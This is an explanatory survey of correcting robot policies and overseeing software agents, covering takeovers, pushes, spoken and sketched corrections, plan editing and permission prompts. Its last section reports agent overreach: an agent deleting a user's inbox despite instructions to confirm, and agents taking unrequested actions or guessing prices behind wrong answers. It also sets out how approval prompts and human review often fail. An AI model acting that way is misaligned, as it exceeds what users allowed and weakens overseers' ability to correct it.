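Returning to an earlier moment also lets the correction start before the mistake has grown. But the software can restore only the robot's pose, not the positions of the objects. If a pen has rolled between the fingers, moving the fingers back doesn't return it to where it was. For this reason, Zhu and colleagues could not use takeovers for one of their five tasks, rotating a marker in the hand.

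### Corrections and reinforcement learning on the 54-number robot

The glove sets all 20 joints of each robot hand, but the policy that learns from it outputs only nine numbers per hand at each step. Zhu and colleagues trained a network to compress the 20 numbers to nine and expand them again. This works because fingers move in coordinated patterns, so fewer numbers can describe their movement, as with the latent actions that let a joystick drive a whole arm.

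With seven numbers for each arm and nine for each hand, the policy outputs 32 numbers instead of 54. Nine per hand was also the maximum possible, because the pretrained model the policy started from accepts at most 32 numbers. Policies that learned from people did about as well with 32 numbers as with the full 54.

The researchers trained the agent on 200 demonstrations per task, then collected two rounds of 50 corrections. On all four tasks that allowed takeovers, the corrections raised success more than the same number of extra demonstrations did.

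However, Zhu and colleagues estimate that 100 episodes of corrections took 3.9 hours of a person's time, including watching the robot and resetting the task, while 100 demonstrations took 2.0 hours. An operator could have recorded nearly 200 demonstrations in those 3.9 hours, so comparing equal numbers of episodes favours the corrections.

Two tasks still failed too often, so the researchers added reinforcement learning. They froze the policy and trained a small network to adjust its output by trial and error, while a person only labelled each attempt as a success or failure and reset the task. In the end, the robot succeeded in 20 out of 20 trials on all five tasks, but corrections account for only part of this:

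| Task | What brought it to 20 out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Picking up a marker | Corrections, though it was already close after the demonstrations |
| Removing the cap | Corrections |
| Writing a word | Corrections |
| Passing the marker from hand to hand | Corrections raised success from 10% to 65% and then 70%, and reinforcement learning raised it to 100% |
| Rotating the marker in the hand | Reinforcement learning alone, from 50% to 100% |

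On the hand-to-hand task, corrections contributed 60 of the 90 percentage points gained, though the second round of 50 corrections added only five. Reinforcement learning added the remaining 30 points with 150 more attempts. It probably couldn't have replaced the corrections, because the policy began with a 10% success rate, and Zhu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning helped little when the starting policy succeeded less than about 20% of the time.

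The compression mattered much more for reinforcement learning than for learning from people. When the small network adjusted the joint commands directly, the success rate ended at 80% on the hand-to-hand task and stayed at 50% on the rotation task. Random changes to separate joints often produced uncoordinated finger movements, while changes to the compressed numbers tended to move the fingers together.

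A perfect score in 20 trials doesn't mean that a policy never fails, because one that fails 10% of the time would pass all 20 about 12% of the time. All five tasks also used the same marker and took no more than about 30 seconds.

### Choosing which seconds to train on

The software can also remove some of the contaminated data afterwards. *DexHiL* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a robot arm and a many-fingered hand. The operator moves the arm with a handheld cube covered in visual markers, which a camera tracks. The arm follows only the cube's movement since takeover. The hand follows the pose of a glove, using a network trained to convert human finger positions to robot ones, so it could still jump if the operator's fingers and the robot's don't match.

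If the operator intervenes several times in one attempt, Han and colleagues keep only the part from the last intervention to the end, discarding the policy's earlier mistakes and any earlier corrections. They also give corrections half the total weight in training, although corrections make up a much smaller share of the data.

After three rounds, the robot pulled a tissue from a pack in 19 of 20 trials, compared with 15 for a policy trained on the same number of episodes without corrections. It picked up a soft toy in 13 of 20 trials, compared with 7. Without the extra weight, the policy trained on corrections succeeded in 16 tissue trials and 4 toy trials, so on the toy task it was no better than the policy trained on ordinary demonstrations. Filtering does not remove a jump at the start of the last intervention, because the retained data begins there.

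Han and colleagues report that their method took 13 minutes of human labour, compared with 20 minutes for demonstrations alone. These totals match the time people spent controlling the robot, at ten seconds per demonstration and three seconds per correction, and don't appear to include time spent watching the robot and waiting for it to fail. Zhu and colleagues, who counted that time, found that corrections took about twice as long as demonstrations.

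### Pushing on a robot that yields

*Compliant Residual DAgger* (CR-DAgger) avoids a handover by keeping the policy running while the operator pushes on a handle attached to the end of the arm. The arm yields like a spring with a stiffness of about 1,000 newtons per metre, so a push of 10 newtons, roughly the weight of one kilogram, moves it about one centimetre. Through the handle, the operator can feel which way the policy is moving the arm. The operator presses a key on the handle to mark when a correction starts and ends. The arm returns to the policy's path as the operator eases off.

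A sensor measures contact forces during the correction. Without these measurements, the recording would show where the robot went but not how hard it should press, and the policy might fail when nobody is pushing the robot.

Xu, Hou and colleagues used these recordings to train a small residual policy, which adds adjustments to the original policy's commands 50 times a second. They tested it on standing up books that lay flat on a shelf and on fitting a belt around two pulleys, with 50 episodes of corrections for each task.

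For comparison, they collected full takeovers with the same handle by setting the arm's stiffness to zero so that the policy no longer affected the arm. Each figure is the success rate in 20 trials.

| Task | Original policy | After full takeovers | After pushes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing up books | 40% | 55% | 100% |
| Fitting a belt | 20% | 40% | 70% |

Both kinds of correction used the same robot and the same kind of residual policy, so this is good evidence that gentle pushes produced better data for that policy than takeovers did. After training on takeovers, the robot sometimes made large, jerky movements, such as pulling its fingers away before a book was standing. Force measurements also contributed, since the best policy without them did 45 percentage points worse on the books and 20 points worse on the belt.

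With the handle, the operator can only shift or turn the whole tool, and can't, for example, loosen a robot hand's thumb. The operator also has to stand beside the robot, and the spring makes large corrections hard work. Holding the arm 20 cm away from the policy's path would take about 200 newtons, the weight of a 20-kilogram suitcase.

### Adjusting the policy or replacing it

Whether to adjust a policy's action or replace it depends partly on what is being adjusted. An operator can make residual corrections while the agent acts, and a network can later learn to make them. Three studies test different combinations.

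| Study | What stayed the same | What the researchers varied | Better result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CR-DAgger | A learned residual policy | How the operator corrected the robot | Pushes, by 45 and 30 points |
| HandITL | Further training of the whole policy | How the operator corrected the robot | Small adjustments, on most tasks |
| I3L | Corrections by full takeover | How the policy learned from them | Retraining the whole policy, by 70 and 46 points |

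For the HandITL comparison, Li, Huang and colleagues started with a policy trained on 20 hours of demonstrations. They trained it further on one hour of small adjustments, full takeovers or new demonstrations, mixed with the original data in the same proportion each time. They scored each resulting policy by how many stages it completed in three long tasks: unscrewing an assembly with a drill, unscrewing one by hand, and sorting small parts.

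The new demonstrations helped only slightly and inconsistently. Both kinds of correction helped more, and small adjustments generally helped most. On average, policies trained on HandITL's corrections scored 19% higher than those trained on standard teleoperation data. Li, Huang and colleagues suggest that small adjustments keep the robot closer to situations the policy will encounter again. Each score comes from only ten attempts per task, so the advantage of small adjustments over full takeovers is less certain than their advantage over new demonstrations.

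The I3L result seems to show the opposite. In two simulated tasks, a person decided when to intervene, and a script then took full control and carried out the correction. After four rounds, retraining the whole policy on these corrections gave success rates of 90.0% and 92.8%. A learned residual policy reached 19.6% and 46.8%, below the original policy's 39.6% and 53.2%.

But these results don't contradict the other two studies, because the residual policy learned from full takeovers. CR-DAgger's residual policy also did much worse when trained on takeovers. After a takeover, the operator's action can differ greatly from what the policy would have done, and Ai and colleagues suggest that these large differences are hard to learn. It therefore seems better to train a residual policy on small adjustments and to use full takeovers for retraining.

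Retraining doesn't always work, though. When Xu, Hou and colleagues retrained their whole policy on both old and new data, success hardly changed. They think the 150 original demonstrations outweighed the 50 corrections. Giving corrections extra weight, as Han and colleagues did, might reduce this problem.

Small adjustments also require a policy that is already roughly right. Xu, Hou and colleagues recommend collecting them only once the policy succeeds at least 10% to 20% of the time. If the robot is reaching for the wrong object, the operator needs to replace its action completely, which again risks a takeover jump. HandITL lets the operator adjust or replace the action with the same glove, but the operator has to choose while the robot is still moving.

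## Correcting robots with words, sketches and goals

An operator who takes over a many-fingered robot with a glove must supply every value the robot needs. It is often easier to say "a bit to the left", draw a line on the camera picture or click on a cup, and let software work out the joint movements. This is a small-scale form of supervisory control in which the operator can change commands every few seconds.

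If a two-armed robot sets 14 joint positions 50 times a second, and each spoken instruction covers four seconds of motion, a person can say one short sentence instead of specifying 2,800 numbers. Those numbers have to come from a lower-level policy that can already carry out the command, so telling the robot to peel off a label achieves nothing if the policy has never learned to do it.

### Words that change what the joystick does

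Cui, Shivakumar and colleagues (2023), in *No, to the Right*, kept the joystick and used words to change its effect. Their system, LILAC, computes the arm's action as

$$a = B(s,\ell)\,z$$

where $z$ is the joystick's two numbers, $s$ describes the robot and the objects around it, and $\ell$ is the last thing the operator said. A network outputs the 6-by-2 matrix $B$. The mapping works like the state-conditioned linear map, with words as an extra input. Here is how a correction works when the operator is putting a book on a shelf:

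1. The operator says "pick up the book and insert it into the bookshelf", and the joystick then moves the arm in the ways that suit this task.
2. The book reaches the shelf at the wrong angle, and neither axis of the stick will level it.
3. The operator says "tilt down a little bit". The software looks up the most similar phrase in its training data, and the network outputs a new matrix that lets the stick control the tilt.
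4. The operator levels the book and presses a button to cancel the correction, which restores the earlier mapping.

The operator chooses the direction with words and the amount with the stick, so they never have to describe a distance. The controls also change only when the operator speaks or presses the button, whereas a language model that selects joystick mappings may change them during a pause.

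The language model GPT-3 classifies each phrase as dependent on the scene, like "towards the blue marker", or independent of it, like "to the left". The network doesn't use the scene for independent phrases, so one recorded example of "to the left" can serve in every situation. Cui and colleagues needed only 50 demonstrations for five tasks, plus corrections that took less than two hours to record.

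Twelve people tried three systems: LILAC, a similar mapping that didn't accept corrections, and a robot that worked alone from the first instruction. They were significantly more successful at grasping, carrying and finishing the task with LILAC. But some participants did most of the task through corrections, moving along one axis at a time, which is much like using ordinary control modes. LILAC also interprets each phrase by itself, so it can't handle "undo that" or "the other way". People disagreed about whether "rotate" and "tilt" referred to their own point of view or the robot's.

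### Spoken corrections that retrain the robot

LILAC requires the operator to steer throughout. In *Yell At Your Robot*, Shi, Hu and colleagues (2024) built a robot that works alone until someone speaks. Every four seconds, a high-level policy uses camera images to generate an instruction, such as "pick up the sponge". A low-level policy turns the instruction into 14 joint positions for two arms.

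To correct the robot, the operator says "stop" and then something like "move a bit to the left". This sentence replaces the high-level policy's instruction. The software saves it with the camera images, starting two seconds before the interruption to allow for the operator's reaction time. Later, the researchers retrain only the high-level policy on these examples, so it learns to output the correction without help. This is HG-DAgger with sentences in place of motor commands.

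The table shows how often the robot completed the last stage of each task without help, and by how many percentage points corrections raised the success rate across all the stages. Each evaluation had 20 trials.

| Task | Last stage, before corrections | Gain with live corrections | Gain after retraining, without help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packing three items into a bag | 0% | 25–50 points | 20–45 points |
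| Filling a bag with three trail-mix ingredients | 20% | 30–45 points | 15–20 points |
| Cleaning sweets off a plate | 60% | 15–25 points | 15–25 points |

Even with a person choosing the instructions, the robot was far from perfect and only a little better than the retrained version. Shi, Hu and colleagues concluded that further gains would have to come from the low-level policy. They had already taught it many corrective movements by recording demonstrations of whatever operators wished they could tell the robot to do.

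Speech is also slow. "Move a bit to the left" takes about two seconds to say, and this robot can perform 100 actions in that time. Stopping the robot first makes the delay harmless when the gripper is holding a sponge above a bag, but it doesn't help much when an object is already slipping.

*Yell At Your Robot* could handle only corrections like those in its human-written data. *Hi Robot* (Shi, Ichter and colleagues, 2025) replaced both policies with larger models that had learned from images and text on the web. The low-level model is π0, a VLA model from Physical Intelligence. The high-level model chooses a new command every second, and immediately when the user speaks. It also receives the camera images, so when someone says "that's not trash", it can connect the remark to the bowl in the gripper, and the robot puts the bowl back.

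Recording thousands of such conversations would have been expensive, so the team generated them with another model. They gave it a moment from a demonstration and the name of the skill, such as picking up a KitKat, and it produced a request that could have led to that action, such as asking for something sweet.

*Hi Robot*'s commands matched what the user wanted over 40% more often on average than GPT-4o's in the same role, across clearing tables, making sandwiches and shopping for groceries. Without a high-level model, π0 did not react to remarks made during the task, but it carried out commands typed by an expert almost flawlessly. The main weakness was therefore in choosing commands, rather than in carrying them out as in *Yell At Your Robot*.

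### Whether the movements follow the words

π0's good results depended on commands of a familiar kind. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?*, tested instructions about how to do a task, such as which end of a carrot to grasp. They collected failed attempts by five VLA models in simulation and had another AI model write a correction for each failure. When they checked 50 of these corrections by hand, 44 matched what had gone wrong.

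They then restarted each failed attempt from the same position in three ways: with the correction, with a reversed correction (such as "right" instead of "left"), and with no correction but new random numbers for the policy. The table shows how often each kind of restart succeeded.

| Models | Failures | No correction | Correction | Reversed correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three general VLA models | 390 | 28.2% | 12.8% | 11.8% |
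| Two VLA models built to follow instructions better | 294 | 11.2% | 6.8% | 3.4% |
| All five, retrained with the original instructions | 1,046 | 13.1% | 5.9% | 3.8% |
| All five, retrained with detailed instructions | 963 | 14.4% | 12.1% | 9.6% |

The comparison with no correction is slightly unfair because the corrected attempts reused the random numbers that had already led to failure. The comparison with reversed corrections doesn't have this problem, and the general models performed almost the same with right and wrong corrections.

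Park and colleagues suspected the training data, in which a single instruction usually describes a whole demonstration. A model can then use the words to identify the task and ignore them while moving. To test this, they wrote a separate instruction for each segment of 43,771 demonstrations. Models retrained on these instructions moved the robot further in the requested direction in about 84% of cases, compared with about 53% for models retrained on the original instructions and 50% expected by chance.

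This also explains why π0 did well in *Hi Robot* and badly here. *Hi Robot* divided its demonstrations into labelled skills lasting one to three seconds, including small movements such as "move the right arm to the left". VLA models seem to follow corrections that resemble their training instructions.

The detailed instructions mostly described directions, and they helped little with anything else. In one test, an invisible barrier blocked one side of a carrot, and the robot was told which side was open. Every successful attempt by any model still passed over the barrier. These were short tasks in one simulator, so other robots might do better.

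### Turning a sentence into a push

Software can also apply a correction without relying on the policy to understand it. Kwon, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026), in *What Can One Sentence Fix?*, add a temporary push to the policy's actions:

1. A person watches a video of the failure and writes a sentence such as "move down more in 1 to 2 seconds".
2. A language model converts it into a direction (down), a size ("more") and a time window (from 1.0 to 2.0 seconds).
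3. The software translates "more" into a push of 50% to 80% of the largest movement the controller allows in one step. "Slightly" means 30% to 50%, and "much" means 80% to 100%.
4. On the next attempt, the push builds up and fades within the time window. The policy does everything else.

The researchers moved the base of a real arm, which made its π0.5 policy miss objects it had previously picked up. With familiar objects, corrections raised success from 10 of 30 trials to all 30 in each of two conditions. With a new object, success rose from 2 of 30 trials to 24. Each correction took 40 to 80 seconds to write and was used for ten trials. Writing one is far too slow for an emergency, but it takes very little work if the same mistake keeps recurring.

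The policy failed every time at folding a shirt and stacking boxes, with or without a correction, because it never got past the first step. Kwon and colleagues also classified the failures of two VLA models in simulation. Only 22% to 23% of the failing instructions involved the right target but the wrong amount of movement. About half involved misinterpreting a phrase such as "the middle bowl", and most of the others involved picking the wrong object. A user can't specify "the other bowl" with a push, though a high-level model like *Hi Robot*'s might act on those words.

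A fixed push can also spoil attempts that would have succeeded. On one simulated task, it rescued 5 of 9 failures but ruined 8 of 41 successes. In simulation, corrections recovered 65 of 139 failures on familiar tasks and 33 of 328 on new ones, but Kwon and colleagues didn't test how many of these attempts would have succeeded on a retry without correction. The real-robot results are more convincing, because the uncorrected arm kept missing in the same way. But the researchers wrote all the corrections themselves, and other people might be worse at judging how large a correction should be.

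The language model GPT-5 mini was shown the same simulated failures and wrote the same kind of correction, but it fixed none of the failures in up to ten attempts. GPT-5 mini is small and dated, but Kwon and colleagues cite similar errors of height and timing when the much newer GPT-6 Astra controls a robot.

### Drawing and clicking

A line on a picture can show a path that would take several sentences to describe. In *RT-Sketch*, Sundaresan, Vuong and colleagues (2025) used hand-drawn sketches to show a robot the result the user wants. They argue that words can be ambiguous, while a photograph can specify details that don't matter. *Sketch-to-Skill* describes software that turns a drawn path into a three-dimensional one, which the robot follows to collect its own first demonstrations.

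*RoboPrompt* (Zou, Shi and colleagues, 2026) lets an operator correct a robot during a task by drawing a path, clicking a point or giving a rough direction. A small VLA model, trained on 500 recordings of the robot moving around, turns this input into a draft of the arm's movement. The model has to fill in the gripper's orientation, the timing and the depth, which a line on a flat picture doesn't specify.

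The robot's main policy then refines the draft. As in Yoneda and colleagues' shared-control method, the software adds noise to the draft and the policy removes it, with $\gamma$ running from 0 (the draft unchanged) to 1 (the policy alone). RoboPrompt raises $\gamma$ each time the policy plans its next few actions:

$$\gamma_m = \min(k_0 + m\,\Delta k,\; N)/N$$

Here $m$ counts the plans made since the drawing, $N$ is the number of steps the policy takes to remove all the noise, $k_0$ is the starting level and $\Delta k$ is the increase per plan. If $N = 10$ and both $k_0$ and $\Delta k$ are 2, $\gamma$ starts at 0.2 and reaches 1 on the fifth plan. The drawing's influence fades by itself, so the operator doesn't have to hand control back.

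In one experiment, the robot had to put bread into a pot or one of two toaster slots. All its demonstrations had the same written instruction, so a user could not specify the target in words. The table shows average progress through the task for three policies.

| Policy | Progress without steering | Progress with steering | Corrections per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 59.6% | 79.9% | 2.6 |
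| Diffusion Policy | 46.5% | 64.7% | 4.2 |
| FastWAM | 46.2% | 57.3% | 3.0 |

The arm moved in the requested direction after at least 97% of corrections. Completing the task was harder, because the policy still had to grasp and insert the bread. After a five-minute introduction, six newcomers made about as much progress as experienced users but needed more corrections. Zou and colleagues believe the experienced users had learned to anticipate failures.

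RoboPrompt can't yet control many-fingered hands. A line can show where a hand should go, but it doesn't show which finger should loosen.

### Choosing among the policy's own plans

Some policies produce a different plan each time they run, so an operator can also correct the robot by choosing among several plans. *Inference-Time Policy Steering through Human Interactions* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) calls the simplest version post-hoc ranking. The policy generates a batch of plans, the operator clicks a point or draws a path, and the robot carries out the plan closest to that point or path. Software agents offer a similar choice when they show a plan for approval.

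Every plan in the batch comes from the policy, so it should at least be a movement the robot can make. But the right plan has to be in the batch. If the policy produces it 5% of the time, a batch of 32 will include it 81% of the time and a batch of five only 23% of the time. If the policy never produces it, choosing among its plans won't help.

The researchers tested this in a simulated maze with batches of 32. With a diffusion policy, which produced varied routes, ranking cut the distance between the drawn path and the robot's route from 0.27 to 0.16 without causing more collisions. With another policy, whose routes were all nearly the same, ranking made no difference.

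Wang and colleagues' best method changes the plans while the policy is still removing noise from them. At each noise level, it repeatedly pulls the plan towards the operator's click or drawing and lets the policy correct the result. In the maze, this cut the distance to 0.10, again without increasing collisions. They also tested it in a toy kitchen, where people tried to make a robot switch to a different skill, such as putting a bowl in the sink instead of the microwave.

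| Kind of steering | Switched to the intended skill | Switched and succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38% | 34% |
| Clicking on the camera picture | 71% | 55% |
| Pushing the arm | 89% | 30% |

Pushing the arm was the surest way to make the robot switch, but it often left the arm in positions from which the policy failed. In CR-DAgger, the operator's pushes instead adjusted a movement already under way. Strong guidance caused a similar problem when people drew paths in virtual reality to show which block to pick up. When the drawing influenced the plan until all the noise was gone, the robot usually went for the right block but successfully picked it up or placed it only 15% of the time. When the drawing influenced only the early steps, this rose to 67%.

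A computer can also choose the robot's movements. *Visual Verification Enables Inference-time Steering and Autonomous Policy Improvement* (2026) describes a system in which a vision-language model draws a path once, at the start of the task. Software then compares five possible movements with that path 15 times a second, which is faster than a person could choose. If the path is wrong, however, the system will keep choosing movements that follow it.

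### Pen, gestures, controllers or a screen

The device people use to point at a goal also affects how hard the work is. In *Comparative Evaluation of an XR Pen-based Control Interface*, Torck, Tornberg and colleagues (2026) asked ten people to send a mobile robot to places in a mock apartment. In three of the four methods, participants wore a mixed-reality headset that drew a virtual ray and arrow over the real room. They pointed at the floor with a pen, a motion controller or a bare hand, and dragged the arrow to set which way the robot should face. In the fourth, they did the same with a mouse on an on-screen map.

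| Measure | Screen | Controllers | Pen | Hand gestures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workload (NASA-TLX, 0–100) | 25.6 | 25.5 | 39.6 | 40.3 |
| Usability (0–100, higher is better) | 68.5 | 77.0 | 56.3 | 57.5 |
| Time to choose the first goal | 4.1 s | 3.1 s | 2.4 s | 5.0 s |
| Goals sent per task | 4.6 | 8.4 | 9.5 | 11.0 |

Workload was lowest with the screen and the motion controllers, and significantly higher with hand gestures than with either. People chose the first goal fastest with the pen, but the time differences were not statistically significant. The device hardly affected the time to finish the task, because the robot spent most of that time navigating on its own.

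When someone held the pen still, the headset sometimes switched to tracking their hand and the display froze, so the results don't show how well a pen would work without this fault. The gesture interface had a more basic problem, because a relaxed hand looks much like the pinch that selects a goal. As a result, people accidentally sent the robot towards their own feet.

Each command in this study set only three numbers, two for position and one for direction, and nobody used the robot's arm. The good result for the screen may not carry over to tasks where the operator must also specify height or tilt.

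### What operators prefer when the robot often fails

Naming goals is less attractive if the robot often fails to reach them. White, Bisland and colleagues (2020), in *Design of a High-level Teleoperation Interface*, asked 25 people to stack three cups with a humanoid robot. With one interface, they clicked on a cup and a destination and the robot did the rest, while with the other they steered the arm with a gamepad. Clicking was faster and had a lower workload on all six NASA-TLX scales.

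The researchers then made the robot miss some grasps on purpose. When the software detected that a cup hadn't moved, it offered three buttons: try again, cancel, or continue if the alarm was false. About 30% of detected errors could be false alarms.

People took longer as the rate of deliberate errors rose from 15% to 45%. Frustration was significantly higher at 45% than at 15%, but the other workload ratings did not change significantly. At the lower error rates, 19 of the 25 people preferred the click interface to the gamepad, and only one of them changed their mind at 45%.

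Even if 45% of attempts failed, picking up a cup would take only 1.8 attempts on average, and each extra attempt took the operator one click. Nearly all the participants had a technical background, though, and the result depends on errors that vary from one attempt to the next. Kwon and colleagues' robot arm kept missing in the same way after they moved its base, so a "try again" button would mostly have repeated the miss.

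## Reviewing the actions of software agents

A language-model agent acts by writing text, which may be an answer, a change to a computer program or a tool call. A tool call is a command that other software carries out, such as deleting a file or sending an email. The text consists of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If the agent can choose from 100,000 tokens at each position, the number of possible outputs of 1,000 tokens is

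$$100{,}000^{1{,}000} = 10^{5{,}000}$$

An operator would have to answer about 16,600 yes/no questions to pick out one of these outputs, by the counting argument used earlier for robots, compared with 180 to pick out one action of the 54-number robot. The real difference is much smaller because nearly all of the outputs are gibberish, but the operator still has to correct a large action with a small input.

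### How text differs from movement

The tokens in a software agent's command are discrete, so an operator can't adjust them slightly, as they could the height of a robot's fork. A small error in a joint angle usually causes a small error in position, but a one-character error in a command can completely change what it does. On a Linux computer, `rm -r build` deletes a folder inside the current one, while `rm -r /build` deletes a folder at the top level of the disk.

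In other ways, text is easier to correct. A thousand tokens of English is roughly 750 words, which most people can read in three or four minutes. Programmers can often undo a bad edit because they keep earlier versions of their code. A software agent can also wait while the operator thinks. An unsent email stays as it is, whereas a robot hand has to keep gripping the drill.

An agent reliably waits for approval only if other software forces it to. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from the researcher's inbox anyway and didn't stop when told to.

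### What the operator sees and can change

| Interface | What the operator does | What it compresses | What the operator can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | Scores the finished output | All judgements about the text into one number | Which part was wrong |
| Labels on spans | Marks passages as false or irrelevant | The faults of each passage into a category | What the text leaves out |
| Direct edit | Rewrites words or code | Nothing in the edited part | Faults elsewhere |
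| Code review | Accepts or rejects a set of changed lines | Many lines into one decision | Effects on code that isn't shown |
| Approval of a tool call | Allows or denies the next command | All the command's effects into one line | What earlier steps put into it |
| Plan editing | Changes the steps before the agent starts | Many later actions into a few sentences | Choices the agent makes within a step |
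| Interruption | Stops the agent, then redirects it or takes over | Nothing, if the operator takes over completely | Errors made while nobody was looking |

Ratings and preferences don't locate the errors in a text, just as they don't for a robot's actions. In 2023, Zeqiu Wu and colleagues addressed this in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*. People marked the passages of an answer that were irrelevant or factually wrong, and the researchers trained a separate reward model for each type of error. People can't mark a passage that is missing, so completeness got one score for the whole answer. Training on this feedback gave better answers than training on overall preferences.

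An edit is an absolute correction because it supplies the right text. Accepting or rejecting a code change is quicker than editing it but conveys less information. The reviewer usually sees the change as a diff, which shows the lines the agent removed and added. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) rates diffs and plans as the most informative displays, but finds that most approval prompts in commercial products show only a raw one-line command.

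### Editing a plan

If the operator corrects a plan, one changed sentence can alter dozens of later actions. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic-UI*, describe a Microsoft research system for web browsing, coding and file handling that combines plan editing with several other interfaces:

1. The user describes a task, and the agent asks a question if the request is unclear.
2. The agent proposes a plan in ordinary sentences. The user can edit the steps or ask for changes, and nothing runs until the user accepts the plan.
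3. While the agent works, the user can pause it or take over its web browser.
4. The agent asks for approval before actions that might be irreversible.
5. At the end, the user can go through the actions behind the answer.

Mozannar and colleagues first tested this with a language model playing the user. The agent answered 30.3% of 162 questions correctly on its own, and 51.9% with a simulated user who had a human-written plan for each question. It asked for help on only 10% of the questions, but relied on the simulated user for the final answer on 18%. Good advice can therefore help a lot, but real users may not have such advice to give.

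*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested real people and found much less benefit. Its 248 participants worked with an agent on six simulated everyday tasks. Some could edit the agent's plan, some could check and correct each action as the agent carried it out, some could do both and some could do neither. The table shows how often the agent completed the task correctly.

| Task | No involvement | Actions only | Plan only | Both |
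|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchanging currency (faulty plan) | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Setting alarms (good plan) | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Planning a trip (good plan) | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
| Average of all six tasks | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

The currency plan put two transactions into one step, so the agent skipped one of them unless somebody split the step. The alarm plan was already correct, and people who edited it often made it worse. The trip plan was also correct, but the agent usually chose an unsuitable itinerary while carrying it out, and only people who checked its actions could fix that error. Editing the plan helped with planning errors and checking actions helped with execution errors, but the overall averages did not differ significantly.

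People were also poor at recognising faulty plans. Among those who couldn't edit the plans, only 3% to 21% distrusted the three faulty ones. This measure slightly underrates their judgment, because the agent sometimes completed a task correctly from a faulty plan. Taking part in either stage made people less confident about it, and taking part in both increased their workload.

When people corrected actions, they specified the right action themselves 445 times and gave feedback in words 254 times. Specifying an action took little effort because the software offered blanks to fill in and a list of possible actions, which robot operators rarely have.

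A software agent can ask for confirmation partway through a task instead of at the end, so that users can catch an early mistake before it spoils every later step. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) compared the two approaches in a study of 48 people, who preferred the intermediate checks.

### Interrupting a running agent

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners who use AI agents and surveyed another 115. In the survey, 69.2% said they interrupt, redirect or stop agents while they work, and 52.3% said they check the result afterwards. But 40.2% said they at least sometimes let agents run with little active monitoring.

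As people gain experience with an agent, they seem to approve fewer steps in advance and interrupt more often. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* analysed millions of interactions, including many with Claude Code, its programming agent. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. According to a summary by jc-aiwiki, this rises to over 40% among users with at least 750 sessions, and the interruption rate increases from 5% to about 9%. These experienced users may have learned when to step in, or they may be giving the agent harder tasks. The figures don't show how many errors users missed.

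People have to notice an error before they can interrupt usefully. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports on 12 employees of a large technology company who used Magentic-UI, apparently in the same sessions that Mozannar and colleagues describe. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them got the right answer.

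Participants mostly wanted to do something else while the agent worked, and some found it hard to tell afterwards what it had done. Several wanted to return to the step that went wrong, change it and continue from there. Zhu and colleagues' robot could return only its own joints to an earlier position. Software can often restore every file, although it can't recall a payment.

### When approval becomes a habit

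Asking permission more often puts an agent under closer supervision only if people read the requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97% and reports that users reject 39% of plans.

These rates limit how much the operator's answers can convey. If someone approves a proportion $p$ of requests, each answer carries on average at most

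$$H = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits of information. This is 0.19 bits for a prompt that people approve 97% of the time, and 0.96 bits for a plan that they approve 61% of the time. A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, though, since most commands may be harmless.

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, and the other 910 approved it. About 17% refused when the command appeared early in a session, compared with about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful, and Anthropic was using the results to promote an automated alternative. Even so, the study is strong evidence that a prompt alone provides little protection.

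People describe their own reviewing more favourably, but many still say they don't read requests carefully. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. However, 76.6% said they check more carefully when a request would let an agent write, delete or gain extra privileges. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 people said they read prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to stop the prompts.

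Some prompts are of little use even to a careful reader. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains. User review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports it analysed. In 80 of those, users had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative.

Yan's study complicates the idea that people would choose better with fewer prompts. In the study, 113 participants, none of whom worked in the software industry, supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions, such as reading bank transactions or buying a lounge pass, went beyond what the user had asked for. One group had to allow or deny every action. For another, a language model first let through the actions it classified as safe. The third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never"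 for each of spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

| Measure | Asked about every action | Automatic review first | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Unrequested actions approved when prompted | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Total time, including setting rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

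The group that saw the most prompts blocked the most unrequested actions. With automatic review, seven of the ten prompts were about these actions, but people were no more likely to refuse them. People who wrote their own rules set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which left most decisions for later. They then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they saw. They may have felt their rules already protected them, but the study didn't test this.

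Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes. All 31 people in the rules group who were asked whether the agent could call the airport to confirm a flight said yes, and they may have wanted the help. Yan also assigned some later participants only to the rules group, which makes the comparison less reliable. An 18-action day is too short to produce much fatigue, so the results are compatible with Anthropic's. More prompts can increase oversight in a short session, but the benefit probably disappears when people see dozens.

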